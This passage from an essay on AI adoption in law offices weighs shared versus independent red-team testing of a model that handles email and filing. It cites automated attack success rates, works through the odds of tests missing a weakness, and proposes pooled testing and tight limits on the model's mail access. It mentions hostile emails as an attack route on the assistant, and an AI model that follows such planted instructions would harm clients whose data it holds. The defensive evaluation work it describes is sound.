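The best argument for relying on shared attack tests is that most organisations can't run good ones themselves. Holmes and colleagues note that many adopters have no evaluation staff, and strong attack tests increasingly depend on specialised software. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An associate at the thirteenth office who spends a day writing hostile emails will probably do no better than those testers. If all her attacks fail, the office will have learned very little, but its staff may feel safer.

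But shared results can produce the same false confidence on a larger scale. Suppose one test has a 30% chance of finding a certain weakness. If twelve offices all rely on that test, there is a 70% chance that none of them learns of the weakness. If they instead run twelve different, independent tests, each with a 30% chance of finding it, and share the results, the chance that they all miss it falls to about 1.4%. Real tests overlap, so the benefit would be smaller, but the offices would still learn more by running different tests than by all relying on one.

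The offices could therefore divide the work. Together they could pay a specialist to attack the configuration most of them use, with their existing safeguards in place, and to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. Each office would check its own permissions, filing rules and outgoing mail, which no outsider can do for it. The offices would also have to protect the successful attacks they share, because a thief could use them too.

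Until such a test exists, the managing partner can check the model's sorting on 200 of her own documents, then let it file attachments and acknowledge messages with a fixed text that can't include client information. It can also draft other replies. A lawyer should send anything that contains client papers, using an account the model can't access.
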